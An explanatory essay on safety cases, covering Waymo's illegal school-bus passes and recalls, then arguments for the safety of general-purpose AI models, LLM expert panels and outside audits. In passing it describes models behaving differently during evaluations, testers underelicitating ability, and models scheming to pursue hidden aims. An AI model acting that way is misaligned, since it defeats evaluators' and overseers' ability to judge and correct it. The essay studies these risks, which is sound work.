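| Finding hazards | How often known situations arise | Whether the list leaves anything out |
| Avoiding collisions | How many simulated crashes the software avoids, compared with a sober, attentive human | Whether the simulation is realistic, and whether that human is the right standard |
| Acceptance criteria | Whether a release meets them | Where to set them, and which risks are unreasonable |
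| Approval | The result of each test | Whether the results together justify release |
| Monitoring | Crashes per million miles | How far miles with older software still count |

Simulation supplies some of the evidence about deaths that the road record can't. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result partly reflects human failings, since software that never speeds or drives drunk will avoid starting many crashes without any special skill. The simulation also wouldn't reveal mistakes that human drivers rarely make, because the reconstructions include only crashes that people had.

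The acceptance criteria depend most on judgement. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for near-perfect ones. That supports a low threshold if only the total number of injuries matters. "Unreasonable risk" is a different standard, because a car could reduce total injuries while still exposing one group of people to a risk that most of us would consider unreasonable.

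### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights and stop arm, because children may be crossing. A safety case for a driverless taxi would need a subclaim that the car stops for such a bus and stays stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, passing near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency had a media report of only this incident. But the cars were covering about two million miles a week, so investigators thought others were very likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 such incidents.

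Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November. The district counted five illegal passes that month and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On 5 December Waymo announced a recall, which for software means a formal, reported repair. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company thought its recent fixes were sufficient and refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service. The district had wanted the cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children.

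Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes the recall statement, in which Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. That can be true even if the subclaim about buses is false. By June 2026 Waymo had been in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. Those 7 don't include illegal passes that hurt nobody. If one of the passes had injured a child, the total would be 8 and the reduction would be 91% instead of 93%, so we can't use the reduction to judge whether the cars stop for school buses.

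The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Repairing the driving software might not prevent such an error, so the argument for the cars needs a further subclaim, that remote assistants answer such questions correctly. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's cars may obey the law on stopping for school buses more often than people do. Unlike one driver's bad habit, though, a fault in Waymo's software or procedures can affect thousands of cars.

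On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's repair worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that the total is confidential. The later incidents show that the cars still didn't reliably stop for school buses, but the software may have improved. Far more school days fell in the year after the fix than in the autumn before it, and the fleet was growing, so most incidents could have come later even if the rate per mile had dropped.

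These incidents are a rebutting defeater for the subclaim about buses. Their effect on other claims varies.

| Claim | What should happen to confidence in it |
|---|---|
| Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers | Almost no change |
| The cars stay stopped for school buses | It should go, until there is good evidence that a repair works |
| Waymo finds such faults before release and can tell when it has fixed them | It should fall, because outsiders found the fault and the incidents continued after the fix |
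| The cars pose no unreasonable risk | The argument no longer supports this until Waymo repairs the fault, narrows the claim or justifies the remaining risk |

The crash record suggests that more pedestrians would be hurt if people drove those miles instead, so the last row does not imply that every car should come off the road. Keeping the cars away from buses at pick-up times would have narrowed the claim while sacrificing much less, and seems to have been the better response while the repair was unproven. Someone who considers only total injuries might disagree, since no published account that Bot Mutiny read describes a child being hurt in these incidents.

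The fault may also belong to a wider class. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. As with the school buses, a temporary instruction overrides the ordinary rules of the road, and ignoring it usually does not cause a crash. Assessors should expect other faults of this kind and not expect crash rates to reveal them. After several recalls, they also can't give the software credit for the chance that it has no faults, as Strigini and Povyakalo's model would allow for a system that had never failed.

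Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March. Judging that claim requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars have met since then and how often anyone would have noticed a violation. Austin could help with both, because the bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Such cameras provide a separate record of what the car should have done, which Herd and Heinemann's monitor had only in a simulator. If they captured 3,000 independent encounters without an illegal pass, the test rule would support an upper limit of one illegal pass per thousand encounters at 95% confidence, while the software and the instructions to remote assistants stayed the same.

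## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models: trials and outside review

A driverless taxi does one job in a few named cities, so Waymo can at least say which streets its safety case covers. Developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no comparable list of uses. People may use the same model to draft a wedding speech, write software for a factory robot or look for a way to break into someone else's computer.

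It is hard to write a safety case for a general-purpose AI model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition, under which the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Kelly thought nobody could argue that even a house brick is safe without a context. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a brick, and often has no given application or operating environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the typical setting as widespread deployment in which many users interact with the model in an open-ended way.

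*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying it beforehand. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so assessors compare the model with an existing method that nobody certified. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed the model in use since the assessment.

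A developer can limit its safety case to one use, or make a claim strong enough to hold in every use. In 2024 most developers took the second approach and relied on claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities.

### Arguing that a model lacks the ability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, set out such an "inability argument" for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The argument's main claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model could not seriously help attackers even without safeguards.

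| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack | The model poses no risk of attacks unlike any seen before | Monitoring of new threats, and plans to revise the case or withdraw the model |
| Known kinds of attack | The model does not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure | Expert advice on which attackers, methods and targets to consider |
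| Choice of test | Poor scores on two sets of security exercises would show this | Experiments and expert opinion on how well the exercises reflect real attacks |
| Result | The model scored no higher than an apprentice | Test results and an independent review of them |
| Quality of testing | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of their methods, and comparison with outside guidelines |

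The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A program can mark them because the solver either finds the text or does not. Developers need only test the easiest ways of causing harm, on the reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage anything harder. That is a reasonable rule for people, but AI models sometimes fail at easy tasks while succeeding at difficult ones.

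The main defeater is that the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, which Goemans and colleagues call underelicitation. In an invented example, apprentices solve 40% of the exercises. A model solves 25% when testers give it only the instructions, which supports the claim, but the same model solves 45% when they add software tools and better prompts, which refutes it. A reader who sees only the 25% score cannot tell how hard the testers tried.

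Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their methods until further effort brings little gain. They also suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a safety margin. If the limit in this example were 20%, even the weaker result would have stopped the developer from making the claim. But choosing the margin means guessing how much better than the testers an attacker might do. A government's hackers may have private data that would improve the model's performance, and testers under commercial pressure may choose exercises the model does badly on. A model may also behave differently during an evaluation than in ordinary use, which weakens test results as evidence.

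Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept and do not answer all of these doubts. The template covers only cyber risk. A full case would need similar arguments about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It would also need to claim that the list of dangers is complete and that the combined risk is acceptable.

An inability argument can work only while the model is weak, and the strongest models may no longer be weak enough. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It would be hard to argue that such a model is no better than an apprentice. Its developer would instead have to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. An argument about safeguards depends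 on how people can reach and use the model, so the developer again has to specify the application and setting.

### Fifty copies of one model as a panel of experts

In 2025 Barrett and five others applied Assurance 2.0 to this template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They first filled a gap in the template, because monitoring and a withdrawal plan might limit the harm from a new kind of attack but can't show that there is no risk of one. They added the claim from the earlier multiplication example, that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of such an attack, and a claim that the attack would do no more than a billion dollars of damage in that time, because no past attack had. They offered these details only as an illustration. A reviewer would probably question the step from past attacks by people to future attacks with AI.

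The claim about seven days is only a small part of the case, yet it rests on seven judgements, three about evidence and four about warrants. The earlier result of 22% left out the warrant that no time is lost between the steps. With the team's illustrative probabilities, including it lowers the figure to 17%, and adding up the doubts instead gives zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each judgement. Barrett's team thought this would be extremely difficult, especially for predictions such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

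To find a better source of probabilities, the team tried the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The team lacked the time and contacts to recruit people, so they used copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of human experts. They gave fifty copies roles such as economist or technology futurist and asked each for a probability. They ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points.

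The team tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but those questions had known answers by then, whereas we may never learn whether a developer would have switched off its model in an emergency that did not occur.

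The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to the cyber template would hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the possibility that testers under pressure would bias the choice of tasks and 73% for the possibility that attackers would have data the testers lacked. The eighth was 19%, for the possibility that models would behave differently under evaluation. If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. This figure is a poor guide to a finished safety case, because the team expected developers to resolve most of the defeaters first.

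The team ran the panel ten times, and the estimates varied between runs with a standard deviation of four to seven percentage points. They present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose answers can be hard to reproduce. But the standard deviation measures how much the panel's average changed between runs, not how much independent experts would disagree. Consistent results can also be wrong, as with the jammed timer in the pump example.

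Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so they probably share many of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all fifty copies would be only about as reliable as the average of two independent experts. The team also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds. Cooke's Classical Model instead gives more weight to experts who have answered similar questions accurately, which seems a better reason to trust them than how little their answers change.

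Barrett's team recommend using calculated confidence to compare versions of an argument, but not relying on it as a measure of the whole case. They expect human experts to supply the probabilities for now, perhaps with help from AI models. They also want common guidelines on assessing confidence, which developers of advanced AI lack, and the use of methods like Assurance 2.0 to search for doubts systematically. For executives, they suggest a diagram that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among reviewers and the numerical confidence, because a single figure could hide a weakness in any of these.

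Their other main recommendation is that people from outside the company try to find flaws in the case. They compare this to a trial, in which the defence lawyer may argue for one side because a prosecutor argues for the other. As an example, they cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. The comparison with a trial works only if the outsiders have enough access and time. Reviewers who could read only the documents the company had chosen would not do much to correct its bias.

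### Whether developers borrowed only the name

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where Hawkins and Kelly also worked on safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers and developers cite industries such as nuclear power and aviation to justify safety cases, but leave out much of what those industries do. Engineers in those industries begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the risk from the others and record who has accepted the remaining risk.

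AI safety cases mostly argue, after a model is finished, that testers have found nothing seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues say this would not be enough in any other safety-critical industry. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument, the gap that Barrett's team tried to fill.

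They reject a proposal to review a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. One reason they give is that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and decided against them. This is one of their weaker objections, because those decisions are poor evidence that the idea is bad, and a risk case could help to counter confirmation bias.

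Goemans and colleagues wrote before this criticism appeared and did not work for AI developers, but they give the main reasons for the narrower approach. They focused on decisions to deploy a model, but acknowledged that earlier decisions, such as whether to train it, also matter. They thought a complete safety case for an advanced model was not feasible in 2024, but that an imperfect one would still make people reason more carefully. They also thought the basic method from other industries would not necessarily transfer well to AI. Lee and colleagues agree that the traditional logic is insufficient on its own for systems whose abilities developers discover only after training. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that formal proof could work for such complex networks.

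How much the traditional approach would help depends largely on how well developers can predict the effects of their design decisions. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker beam strengthens a wing, but an AI developer who leaves dangerous material out of the training data would need tests to find out whether this removed the dangerous ability. A record of the whole development process would therefore still depend heavily on testing the finished model. But it would show reviewers which hazards the developer had considered, and it might reveal a problem while there was still time to train the model differently.

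Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an argument that a model will not lead to a catastrophe. The argument covers two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and deception by the model, and lists measures against each during development, at deployment and afterwards. It covers more of the model's life than the cyber template does, but its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular model, so nobody could use it to approve a real system.

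They also argue that developers have no reason to use safety cases if they adopt none of the established methods. This goes too far, because stating an argument explicitly can help reviewers find its flaws even when the developer hasn't followed those methods. The established methods are sensible, but nobody has shown that they prevent accidents, and there is little direct evidence for them, as Habli himself and Wilkinson have acknowledged.

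### What the trial of "understanding" did and did not test

A company that uses a general-purpose model in one product can define the specific application that the model itself lacks. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues used such a case to try out Bloomfield's proposal, based on Elgin's philosophy, for checking whether decision makers understand a safety case. For twelve weeks, four people played technical experts and decision makers at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. The team had to keep the risk of injury very low and losses from faulty code below $10 million.

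The team hoped to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the model, much as the pump's maker might reuse a motor supplier's test report. That case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. The team could not resolve serious doubts about the case and its relevance to RobotCorp, so they limited the proposal to RobotCorp's product developers. Eventually they changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

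Barrett and colleagues also widened the system under review to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings. When they compared their case with British guidance on the risks posed by a company's own staff, they noticed several dangers they had left out. They conclude that trying to justify their understanding improved the engineering as well as the documents.

This is plausible, but the trial had no comparison group. Four capable people who spent twelve weeks on an ordinary safety review might also have noticed that the original proposal was unworkable. Bloomfield, who devised the method, supported the team and co-wrote the paper. RobotCorp's new controls had not been implemented, so the team had little evidence to assess them with, and it did not analyse the remaining risk. The trial also lacked the commercial pressure that the method is supposed to help address,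 because the chief executive was fictional and had no shareholders or release date to consider.

Nobody took the tests of understanding that the team designed. However, preparing the Personal Understanding Statements made team members admit gaps in their knowledge, even though they had worked on the case. To test the method properly, researchers could give the same case to forty managers and have half prepare such statements. The researchers could then describe changes to the system to both groups and see which better predicted the consequences.

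The other scenario was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which concerns future superhuman AI. The team only sketched how the method might apply to it. There was no particular system to describe, so the analysis had to rely much more on theory and indirect evidence.

One obstacle for real companies is that they need information from the model's developer. Barrett and colleagues say developers do not currently provide safety cases that customers could use to build their own arguments about controls. RobotCorp could test the agent on its own software, but it could not reconstruct how the developer had trained the model.

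### What outside auditors are asked to assure

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also lists internal monitoring as a separate layer. The accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed to the following deadlines, as reported in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

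| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", and the controls should ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". The commitments, as reported, name no audit standard, and Stan notes that they also set no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the internal standards are due, so an auditor who starts in December may have nothing definite to audit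 against until the company supplies its own standards.

Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers of advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law as the first in any state to do so. The auditors must come from outside the company, whereas most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment under the EU AI Act themselves.

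Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, auditors check a subject against suitable criteria and give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though not to zero. They word their conclusion positively, for example that a company's statement is correct "in all material respects". For limited assurance, they do less work and accept a higher risk of being wrong. They word this conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the statement is incorrect.

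Suppose a developer states that it correctly recorded the results of all its safety tests. For limited assurance, the auditors might interview staff and look for odd patterns in the records. For reasonable assurance, they would also examine a sample of tests in detail, which is an ordinary task for an auditor with full access. If 60 randomly chosen records contained no errors, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence, by the failure-free test rule, that at most 5% of all the records are wrong.

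No similar sample could show that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. The auditors would have to sample from all the ways anyone might use the model, including methods nobody has invented yet. They could check that the testers followed published guidelines, but the guidelines might be inadequate.

The table applies this distinction to statements that a developer might make. The answers are judgements about what the available evidence could support today.

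| Developer's statement | Level of assurance that seems possible today |
|---|---|
| "We formed a safety team by 31 December" | Reasonable, from contracts and staff records |
| "We ran the tests that our policy requires and recorded the results correctly" | Reasonable, if the auditors have full access |
| "Our safety controls worked throughout the year" | Limited at first, and only if the company defines "worked"; perhaps reasonable after a year of good records |
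| "Our testers drew out the model's full ability" | Neither, though auditors could check whether the testers followed a named guideline |
| "The model poses no unacceptable risk" | Neither, because there are no agreed criteria for an unacceptable risk |

Limited assurance sounds more modest and takes less work, but it still requires suitable criteria, which the last two statements lack. A limited assurance report would also be easy to misread. If testers found no dangerous ability and auditors then reported that nothing had come to their attention, a customer might count two independent reasons for confidence. There would be only one if the auditors had just read the testers' report, as there was when QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it.

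Auditors could say more if regulators or standards bodies set the criteria in advance. For the cyber template, these could specify which exercises to use, what score is too high, how much effort testers must make and who may repeat the tests. An auditor could then give reasonable assurance that a model had passed. The people who chose the exercises and the score would still have to judge whether passing meant that the model was safe.
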